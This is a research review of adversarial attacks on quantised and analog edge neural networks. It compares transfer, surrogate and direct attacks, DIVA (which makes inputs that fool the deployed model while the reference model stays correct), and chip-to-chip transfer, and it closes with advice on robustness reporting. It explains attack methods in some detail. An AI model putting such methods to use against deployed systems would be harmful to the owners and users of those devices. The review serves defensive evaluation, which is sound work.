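Most microcontroller software uses 8-bit integers, and engineers often round a trained network without training it again. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) studied networks rounded this way, so the full-precision and quantised versions come from the same trained weights. The study used 16-bit and 8-bit formats from TensorFlow Lite Micro on three image tasks: CIFAR-10, detecting whether a person is in a picture, and identifying diseases of coffee plants. Rounding to 8 bits lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

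They generated adversarial images on each full-precision network, rounded the images to the target's number format and tested them on the target. The table gives the remaining accuracy for six of the attacks on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the average change to each pixel value, calculated from the reported totals. Its unit is 1/255, the gap between neighbouring 8-bit values.

| Attack | Average change | Full precision | 16 bits | 8 bits |
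|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| C&W, limiting the largest change | 1.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Square, limiting the largest change | 2.8 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| GeoDA | 3.1 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| C&W, limiting straight-line length | 0.2 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |

C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class. DeepFool moves the input towards the nearest decision boundary, and GeoDA uses only predicted labels to estimate where that boundary lies.

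The same 8-bit network looks almost defenceless against AutoAttack but fairly robust against DeepFool, partly because the attacks stop at different distances from the full-precision network's boundary. DeepFool, GeoDA and Square stop at or just beyond it, and even 16-bit rounding puts many of their images back on the correct side. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD that keep raising the loss within a fixed budget, which usually carries the image well past the boundary. The first C&W attack also ended further from the clean image than the second, with perturbations about three times as long.

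Ravikumar and colleagues saw the same pattern without any quantisation. Between their ResNet-18 networks, 90% of PGD images transferred, but only 6% of DeepFool images and 4% of C&W images did. When they ran C&W until the wrong class led by a wide margin, 83% transferred, but the perturbations were more than five times as long.

Another reason is that the 8-bit network receives an 8-bit image. If the clean value was already an 8-bit level, rounding erases any change smaller than half the gap between adjacent levels, and DeepFool changed each value by about a quarter of that gap on average. This probably explains why DeepFool's images lost so much more strength between 16 and 8 bits than GeoDA's did. It would also explain why the 8-bit network's accuracy fell in sudden steps as Costa and Pinto raised PGD's budget, while the 16-bit network's accuracy followed the full-precision curve smoothly.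 An attacker can avoid this loss by rounding the image during the search.

Costa and Pinto conclude that how well an attack transfers depends on the combination of attack and model. DeepFool's images reduced the 8-bit coffee network's accuracy to 40.6%, about half the CIFAR-10 figure. PGD transferred best to the person detector. AutoAttack transferred to all three 8-bit networks, reducing their accuracies to 9.8%, 2.2% and 9.5%.

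They also blame gradient misalignment, but their measurements don't fit their attack results well. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the full-precision and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks. If that were true along the path of an attack, PGD images should hardly transfer, yet PGD reduced the accuracy of both networks equally at every budget. They computed the cosines after converting the quantised networks back to floating point, and an error in that conversion might explain the mismatch.

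### When the direct attack misses

Costa and Pinto also attacked the quantised networks directly, using only attacks that need no gradient. The table compares the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under each direct attack with its accuracy under the same attack transferred from the full-precision network. The Boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, then moves it closer to the clean image.

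| Attack | Needs | Direct | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, limiting the largest change | Scores | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square, limiting straight-line length | Scores | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary | Label | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | Label | 13.0% | 66.2% |

The three score-based attacks did worse on the target itself than on the full-precision copy, and ZOO left accuracy at its clean value. Costa and Pinto attribute this to gradient masking. When they estimated gradients by making small changes to the input, 88% of the gradient entries were zero at 8 bits, compared with 70% at full precision. Rounded scores may add to the problem, because a very confident network's 8-bit scores may not change until the attacker has altered the image considerably. Square then has no score changes to show which of its random squares helped.

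The two label-only attacks don't rely on small changes in the scores, and they worked far better when run directly on the device than when transferred from the digital model. A tester's conclusion about this network would have depended on the choice of attack, ranging from robust with only ZOO and Square to defenceless with only Boundary.

Boundary's perturbations had an average straight-line length of 1.38 on the 8-bit network, compared with 0.19 at full precision. Costa and Pinto infer that quantisation moves images further from the decision boundary, but the length of the perturbation an attack finds is only an upper limit on that distance. The transferred AutoAttack perturbations had an average length of 0.17 before rounding, and they reduced the same 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. Closer adversarial inputs therefore existed for most images, and Boundary failed to find them.

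Costa and Pinto ran no direct gradient attacks because the number format has no exact gradient. An attacker could still use approximate gradients, so these direct results don't show the worst case.

### A surrogate trained on the device's answers

An attacker without the full-precision network can train a surrogate on the device's outputs, as Roy and colleagues did with simulated crossbars. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, assume an attacker who has a device for a few hours and sees only its predicted labels. The attacker replaces the camera with a microcontroller that feeds in images, and reads each label from an output pin.

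They sent 50,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set to an 8-bit network and recorded the labels. They then trained a larger full-precision network, ResNet-50, to reproduce those labels. This surrogate matched the 8-bit network's label on about 83% of images. They ran PGD on the surrogate with a budget of 8/255 and transferred 1,000 adversarial images to the 8-bit network, whose accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%.

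This attack lies between a same-platform attack and pure transfer, in which the attacker learns nothing from the device. The attacker queries the device on 50,000 training images in advance, then searches for adversarial examples without it. If the device's rounding changes the label it assigns to a training image, the surrogate can learn that change. But the queries don't include the altered test images that PGD later generates, so the surrogate has to extrapolate the device's decision boundary around them.

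The surrogate may have learned little about the device's arithmetic. The attacker queried the device with the target's training images, so most of the device's answers probably matched the publicly available correct labels. Surrogates of the full-precision version agreed with it just as often. Training another ResNet-50 on the correct labels and transferring its adversarial images to the device would show how much the queries contributed.

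Huckelberry and colleagues compare their attack with the direct attacks of Costa and Pinto. The table gives the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, and the largest change to any value on the 8-bit network.

| Attack | Largest change | Fall, 8 bits | Fall, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the surrogate | 0.03 | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| Square, limiting straight-line length | 0.22 | 19.7 | 41.0 |
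| Square, limiting the largest change | 0.01 | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| ZOO | 0.00 | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Boundary | 0.08 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA | 0.08 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The surrogate attack beats the best direct score-based attack by 27.6 points on the 8-bit network, but the attacks had different limits on perturbation size. One version of Square could change each value by only about a third as much as PGD could. The other could change individual values far more, but its perturbations had an average length of 0.75, while a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of 1.74. The clean accuracies also differ by about two points, because Huckelberry and colleagues copied the older figures instead of repeating the attacks.

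Boundary and GeoDA, which also need only labels, cut accuracy by 81.0 and 74.5 points. They allowed larger changes and needed thousands of queries for every image, so 1,000 images would take millions of queries. The surrogate needs its 50,000 queries only once. Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that these would take 3.4 hours on their slowest board and half an hour on their fastest. The surrogate loses this advantage if an attacker wants to alter only one image, because 5,000 queries would take about 20 minutes at the slowest board's speed.

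The last two columns of the table do not support the claim by Huckelberry and colleagues that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. The surrogate attack does almost equal damage to both versions, and they note that the images transfer equally well to both. The attack ranks higher on the 8-bit network because ZOO and Square fail there, which is good evidence that earlier tests overstated the robustness of quantised networks, but not that the hardware has a new weakness.

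On the person detector, the surrogate attack cut accuracy by only 10.4 points with PGD and 12.7 with FGSM. A more likely explanation than the one Huckelberry and colleagues suggest is that the surrogate was poor, since it was only about 72% accurate on this task, compared with 85.6% for its target. They suggest that a network with only two classes is harder to attack because it has a single simple boundary. However, when Costa and Pinto transferred AutoAttack images from the full-precision version of their person detector, the 8-bit version was only 2.2% accurate.

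### Should the surrogate be quantised too?

Huckelberry and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the device used 8-bit integers, but they left the surrogate in full precision. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a quantised surrogate works better. They attacked ResNets on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, using PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The table gives the attack success rate on three of their six number formats and the average over all six.

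| Surrogate | Target | 32 bits | 8 bits | 2 bits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32 bits | ResNet-18 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 85.4% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-18, 2 bits | ResNet-18 | 91.8% | 92.1% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-18, 32 bits | ResNet-34 | 83.3% | 82.1% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-18, 2 bits | ResNet-34 | 80.8% | 81.0% | 89.2% | 83.0% |

When both networks had the same architecture, attacks worked best between similar bit widths, as Bernhard and colleagues had found, but when the architectures differed, the 2-bit surrogate did better on average. In attacks from ResNet-34 on ResNet-18, the 2-bit surrogate worked best at every target bit width. Yang and colleagues then trained a single surrogate to work at several bit widths, which made attacks on quantised networks even more successful.

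The choice of surrogate mattered less for an 8-bit target. A full-precision surrogate with the same architecture fooled it 99.0% of the time, and the two surrogates performed about equally when ResNet-18 was used to attack ResNet-34. However, the perturbation budget was twice the usual 8/255, and a large budget can hide differences between surrogates.

### Inputs that fool the device but not the reference model

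*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) presents DIVA, an attack that looks for images that the quantised network gets wrong but the original full-precision network still gets right. The attacks described so far aim to cause the same mistakes in both networks.

Such images are useful to an attacker because many companies check suspicious inputs only on the original model. Hao and colleagues cite Facebook's estimate that its networks run on more than 2,000 different chip designs, which may require thousands of adapted versions of each network. Testing every version is expensive, so companies validate and debug against the original.

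DIVA maximises

p_original(x + δ, y) − c · p_adapted(x + δ, y),

where each p is the probability that a network gives to the correct class y, and c sets how much the attacker cares about fooling the device compared with escaping the reference. Hao and colleagues usually set c to 1 and maximised the expression with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

In one example, both networks recognised a photograph of a pineapple, the original with a probability of 100.0% and the quantised network with 98.5%, so the expression was 0.015. After the attack, the original still gave "pineapple" 76.1%, but the quantised network gave "cairn" (a pile of stones) 79.2%. That left at most 20.8% for "pineapple", so the expression rose to at least 0.55.

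Ordinary PGD on the quantised network usually lowers both probabilities, because the two networks respond similarly to most changes. DIVA follows the gradient of the difference between them, so when c is 1, a change that affects both equally does not increase that difference. The attack therefore relies on the same disagreements between platforms that weaken a transferred attack.

Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on three ImageNet classifiers, using 8-bit versions that they had trained further to recover accuracy. They used only test images that both versions classified correctly. DIVA fooled the quantised networks on 95.1% to 97.0% of these images, 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points less than PGD. But 92.3% to 97% of DIVA's images fooled the quantised network while the original stayed correct, compared with 30.2% to 50.9% of PGD's. Across their main tests, including some with less attacker access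 and a stricter definition of success, DIVA was 1.9 to 4.2 times as likely as PGD to fool the quantised network but not the original.

An attacker doesn't need access to the company's servers. Hao and colleagues also considered an attacker who extracted only the quantised network from a device and trained a full-precision surrogate to imitate it. This attacker fooled the quantised network but not the original full-precision model on 71.1% to 96.2% of images. When the attacker used surrogates for both networks, the rate was 30.3% to 77.2%.

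The ImageNet experiments simulated quantisation in software. For a face-recognition network, Hao and colleagues converted the quantised version to a real 8-bit TensorFlow Lite model for the type of processor found in phones. TensorFlow Lite doesn't provide gradients, so they used gradients from the simulation used in training. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, although the two versions differed by only 0.4 points in clean accuracy.

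Adversarial training made the attack much harder. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, with c set to 5, DIVA fooled the quantised version but not the original on 12.8% of images, compared with 10.5% for PGD. Lowering c to 1.5 widened DIVA's lead to about 10 percentage points.

A company that replays suspicious images only on its reference model would see correct answers for almost all of DIVA's images and could conclude that no attack had taken place. It would also miss a third to a half of the images made with ordinary PGD on the quantised network. Quantisation also causes errors on clean images. Across 30,000 of them, the quantised ResNet-50 misclassified 1,510 that the original got right, although its overall accuracy was only 2 points lower. To catch both kinds of failure, the company has to replay the images on the deployed version, or on a copy that reproduces its integer arithmetic exactly.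 Its engineers can also run DIVA before release to find images on which the two versions disagree.

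## Which attackers can reach the device, and which test fits each of them?

Some attackers have only a network that a company has published. They generate adversarial inputs on a digital model, so the test for this attack transfers inputs from that model to the device. Others have bought the device and can run whatever they like on it, so the test for their attack generates the inputs on the device itself.

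| What the attacker holds | Inputs generated on | Inputs evaluated on | What a good score would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published digital model | Full-precision software | The device | The device resists these attacks from people who ignore its hardware |
| A software model of the chip type | Simulated chip | The physical chip | Knowing the design is not enough for these attacks to succeed |
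| Another unit of the same product | The attacker's unit | The target unit | Capturing one unit does not expose the rest to these attacks |
| The target unit | The target unit | The target unit | These attacks fail even with access to the device |

Two analog chips of the same design have different programming errors, so the source-target grid needs a separate row and column for each chip. Digital units running the same software usually compute the same function, so an attack generated on one is effectively a same-platform attack on all of them.

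In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by how they reach a device. Some can only choose inputs and observe outputs, while others control its software, hold a captured unit, or can open the chip in a laboratory and probe its wiring. The type of access matters most when an attacker targets one particular unit. Someone who can only send it images and read its scores could run Square or OnePixel, but not the PGD attack on IBM's chip, which needed the inputs to every layer. Oesch and colleagues therefore want every security claim to specify the attacker's resources, including queries, time, equipment and the number of captured devices.

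### The case for transfer tests

Lammie and colleagues give reasons to expect few attackers to generate adversarial inputs on an analog chip. The attack is slow and requires signals from inside the circuit that an outsider can hardly measure. Even OnePixel requires the class scores, which take considerable knowledge of the hardware to measure. They also argue that the inputs are "specific to that particular instance" of the hardware, and so of little use against many chips at once.

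If they are right, most real attackers will generate their inputs somewhere other than the device, and a transfer test measures what those attackers can achieve. This is a good reason to run transfer tests, but a weaker reason to run only those tests.

Many edge devices are on sale to anyone, so an attacker can buy one and query it at leisure. The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues on microcontrollers needed only predicted labels and a few hours with the device. They estimate that running the Square attack directly on the same three boards would take between 9 and 136 hours for CIFAR-10, depending on the board and the version of the attack, so even the slowest case would take less than a week.

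Some attackers can reach a device without having physical possession of it. Oesch and colleagues describe a 2021 break-in at the security company Verkada, where hackers reached 150,000 customers' cameras over the network, though they did not attack the cameras' neural networks.

Access will probably also become easier, because once someone works out how to read a chip's internal signals, they can publish the method for others to use. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that the firmware of many embedded devices is difficult or impossible to update, so a method discovered years after a product's release may still work on it.

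In the IBM experiments, inputs generated on a software model of the chip fooled the physical chip about as often as they fooled the model. An attacker with a good model of the chip type therefore doesn't need to measure anything on the target. Building such a model is still a barrier, since Lammie and colleagues checked theirs against measurements from real hardware.

### Does an attack on one unit work on the next?

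An attacker who extracts a network from one digital device can usually use it to attack others that run identical copies. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses against these attacks. Adversarial training blocked none of them. A network with random layers blocked at most 5.19% on a single try, and only 0.78% when the attacker could try ten times.

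The company's servers may be at risk too. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) reports that inputs generated on published on-device networks fooled the related server-side networks up to 100% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues propose giving every device a slightly different network. Their method, VeilNN, adds and rearranges parts of the original network and alters its weights. At a fairly high alteration setting, inputs generated on one altered network fooled the others 45.51% of the time. Inputs generated on the original fooled the altered networks 80.03% of the time, so an attacker with the original was more dangerous than one with a captured device.

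The same could happen with analog chips, because an engineer writes the same intended weights to every chip and each chip adds its own errors. Suppose these errors are independent, with standard deviation σ. The weights on a chip then differ from the intended weights by about σ, but the weights on two chips differ from each other by

√(σ² + σ²) ≈ 1.41σ.

An attacker who measures n chips and averages their weights gets within σ√(1 + 1/n) of the target chip's weights, which is 1.12σ for four chips. The average never gets closer than σ, no matter how many chips the attacker measures, and the published digital weights are already that close.

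A captured chip is more useful for learning errors that all units share, such as those from wire resistance or converter rounding. Whether it is a better source of attacks than the digital model therefore depends on how much of the error is shared. The distance between the source's weights and the target's only roughly predicts how well an attack transfers.

No published experiment appears to have generated adversarial inputs on one physical analog chip and tested them on another of the same design. Lammie and colleagues state that such inputs are specific to one chip, but they report no test on a second. Their main comparison gives some reason to doubt a strong version of this claim, because inputs generated on the software model did fool the physical chip. The model has its own randomly sampled programming errors, so it behaves much like another unit of the same design.

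In the closest experiment, Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021, *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*) simulated chips whose output converters had fixed offsets that differed from chip to chip. They estimated the size of these offsets from 1,000 circuit simulations. They then retrained the network briefly for each chip to recover its accuracy, and generated adversarial CIFAR-10 images with the C&W attack. The table gives chip 1's accuracy on images from three sources.

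| Network and converter offsets | Clean | Original software network | Chip 1's weights, run in software | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, largest | 89.39% | 73.95% | 83.43% | 62.10% |
| VGG-8, smallest | 91.46% | 74.40% | 51.22% | 64.30% |
| DenseNet-40, largest | 91.04% | 84.59% | 87.69% | 87.20% |
| DenseNet-40, smallest | 91.81% | 84.19% | 84.65% | 86.30% |

The images generated on chip 2 reduced chip 2's own accuracy to 0%, so most of them failed to transfer. Chip 2 was still a better source of attacks against VGG-8 than the original software network, by 9 to 12 points across the four converter designs tested, but it was slightly worse against DenseNet-40.

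The fourth column describes an attacker who has read the retrained weights from the target but ignores its converter offsets. With small offsets on VGG-8, this was the most damaging of the three attacks. With large offsets it was the least damaging, because the retrained weights no longer suited a network without those offsets.

These results probably understate how well attacks transfer between chips. C&W images lie just past the decision boundary, and Ravikumar and colleagues saw only 4% of them transfer between software networks. The rate between the DenseNet-40 chips was similar, at 4% to 7%, excluding images whose classification the attack corrected. The choice of attack could therefore explain most of the failures. Retraining each chip separately also made the chips' weights differ more, which may have reduced transfer further.

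Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea on digital hardware in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*. Running a chip at too low a voltage causes errors. These occur in the same places each time on one chip, but in different places on another. The defence classifies every image twice, at normal and at low voltage, and rejects the image if the answers differ.

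One test used C&W images generated on one device and run on a simulated second device with different errors. The defence detected 81% of the images when 0.2% of the computations had errors, and 100% when 2% did. At the lower error rate, it detected 88% of the images from an attacker who had no device and added random noise to the model while generating them, so having another unit lowered detection by only 7 percentage points. Again, C&W was the only attack tested, and an attacker could instead search for images that both runs misclassify in the same way.

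Researchers could settle the question for analog hardware by writing the same weights to several physical chips, running PGD on some of them and testing the resulting images on the others. Oesch and colleagues propose this kind of test for fleets of devices with different networks, and recommend reporting how attack success varies with the number of captured units. Testing images generated on the digital model and the simulated chip on the same units would show whether capturing a chip gives the attacker any added advantage.

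### Why testing random devices misses the worst one

Chips of the same design differ, so testing one chip, or averaging over several, doesn't show how badly the worst chips might perform. Testing more randomly chosen chips helps surprisingly little.

Suppose a device has 32 components, each with an error between −1 and 1, and the errors add up. The total reaches its maximum of 32 only if every component is at its limit in the same direction. In a random device, most of the errors cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only about 3.3. The largest total is typically about 10.5 among 1,000 random devices and about 14 among 100,000. Adversarial perturbations similarly do more damage than random noise of the same size because their small effects add up instead of mostly cancelling.

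In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulated optical processor. The processor ran networks that predict physical quantities, such as the pressure in a flowing liquid. Each of its 32 settings, which included the alignment of its optical parts, could vary within a tolerance. For 120 trained networks, the researchers compared random devices with devices they found by searching for large errors, using gradients and several gradient-free methods.

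In every network, the search found a device with a larger error than any of 1,000 random devices. Its error was 1.08 to 3.10 times the largest error among the first 200 random devices, with a median of 1.79. The search used 16,256 evaluations, so the researchers gave random sampling the same number on 24 of the networks. The device found by the search still had 1.21 to 2.26 times the largest random error. Random devices with every setting at one of its limits came closer, with an error within 10% of the search's result on 8 of the 24 networks.

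This study altered the hardware and left the inputs clean, so it doesn't measure adversarial robustness. Its tolerances were also representative values, not measurements of a real processor. But analog image classifiers seem to have the same problem. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which the worst combination of small weight errors made the classifiers mislabel almost every image. Random sampling found nothing nearly this bad even after 100,000 runs, although the average accuracy appeared to have settled.

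A fair objection to designing for the worst device is that nobody chooses a chip's manufacturing errors, and the worst combination may never occur in a shipped chip. In the optical simulation, the chance that a randomly drawn device would be as bad as the one found by search was at most 0.37% for each network. Qin and colleagues therefore suggest a percentile as a more practical target, such as the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips reach.

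Estimating that percentile still takes many chips. A tester must draw 299 chips at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. For the worst 5%, 59 chips are enough. An attacker who can choose among units will look for a weak one, so the weakest chips matter more under attack than the average.

### What a hardware robustness report should contain

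Readers can match a result to an attacker only if the report includes enough detail about the test. A useful report would include:

- the source and target platform for every result, whether each was physical or simulated, and what the attacker could observe;
- the same test images and perturbation budget on every platform, with comparable search effort, stated in steps or queries;
- clean accuracy beside every adversarial accuracy;
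- repeated runs on noisy devices, with the spread of the results and the number of tries the attacker gets;
- at least one gradient attack and one gradient-free attack, both generated on the target where possible;
- the number of units tested, and the lowest score among them as well as the average;
- the worst result for each image across all the attacks.

An attacker's chance of success on a noisy chip rises with the number of tries. An input that fools the chip on half of its passes has an 87.5% chance of fooling it at least once in three independent passes. The same chip therefore needs one score for a car that reads a road sign once and another for a door lock that allows repeated attempts.

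Noise also biases the worst result per image downward. Suppose three attacks each produce an input that the chip classifies correctly on half of all passes. If the tester runs each input ten times and keeps the lowest score, that score will average about 3.7 correct out of ten instead of 5. Scoring the chosen input on fresh passes avoids this bias.

The table below gives an example of such a report, with invented numbers, for an analog chip and the digital network it replaces. The tests use the same 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255 for both platforms. The chip's scores are single-try averages over ten passes. Clean accuracy is 90% for the digital network and 86% for the chip.

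| Inputs generated on | Attack | Digital network | Chip, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital network | PGD, 100 steps | 12% | 38% |
| Digital network | Square, 5,000 queries | 18% | 47% |
| Software model of the chip | PGD, 100 steps | 25% | 27% |
| Chip, unit 2 | PGD, 100 steps | 29% | 30% |
| Chip, unit 1 | PGD, 100 steps | 31% | 22% |
| Chip, unit 1 | Square, 5,000 queries | 36% | 26% |
| Worst result per image | All of the above | 10% | 17% |

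The top row alone would show the chip with an advantage of 26 points. Comparing the attacks generated on each platform reduces the advantage to 10 points, and taking the worst result for each image reduces it to 7. The bottom row is lower than every row above it because different attacks succeed on different images.

The owner of this imaginary chip would gain 7 points under attack and lose 4 points on clean images. A research team that could read the chips' class scores but not their internal signals could not run PGD on unit 1 or unit 2 and would have to leave those two rows empty. It could still publish the other rows if it said which attackers they represent.
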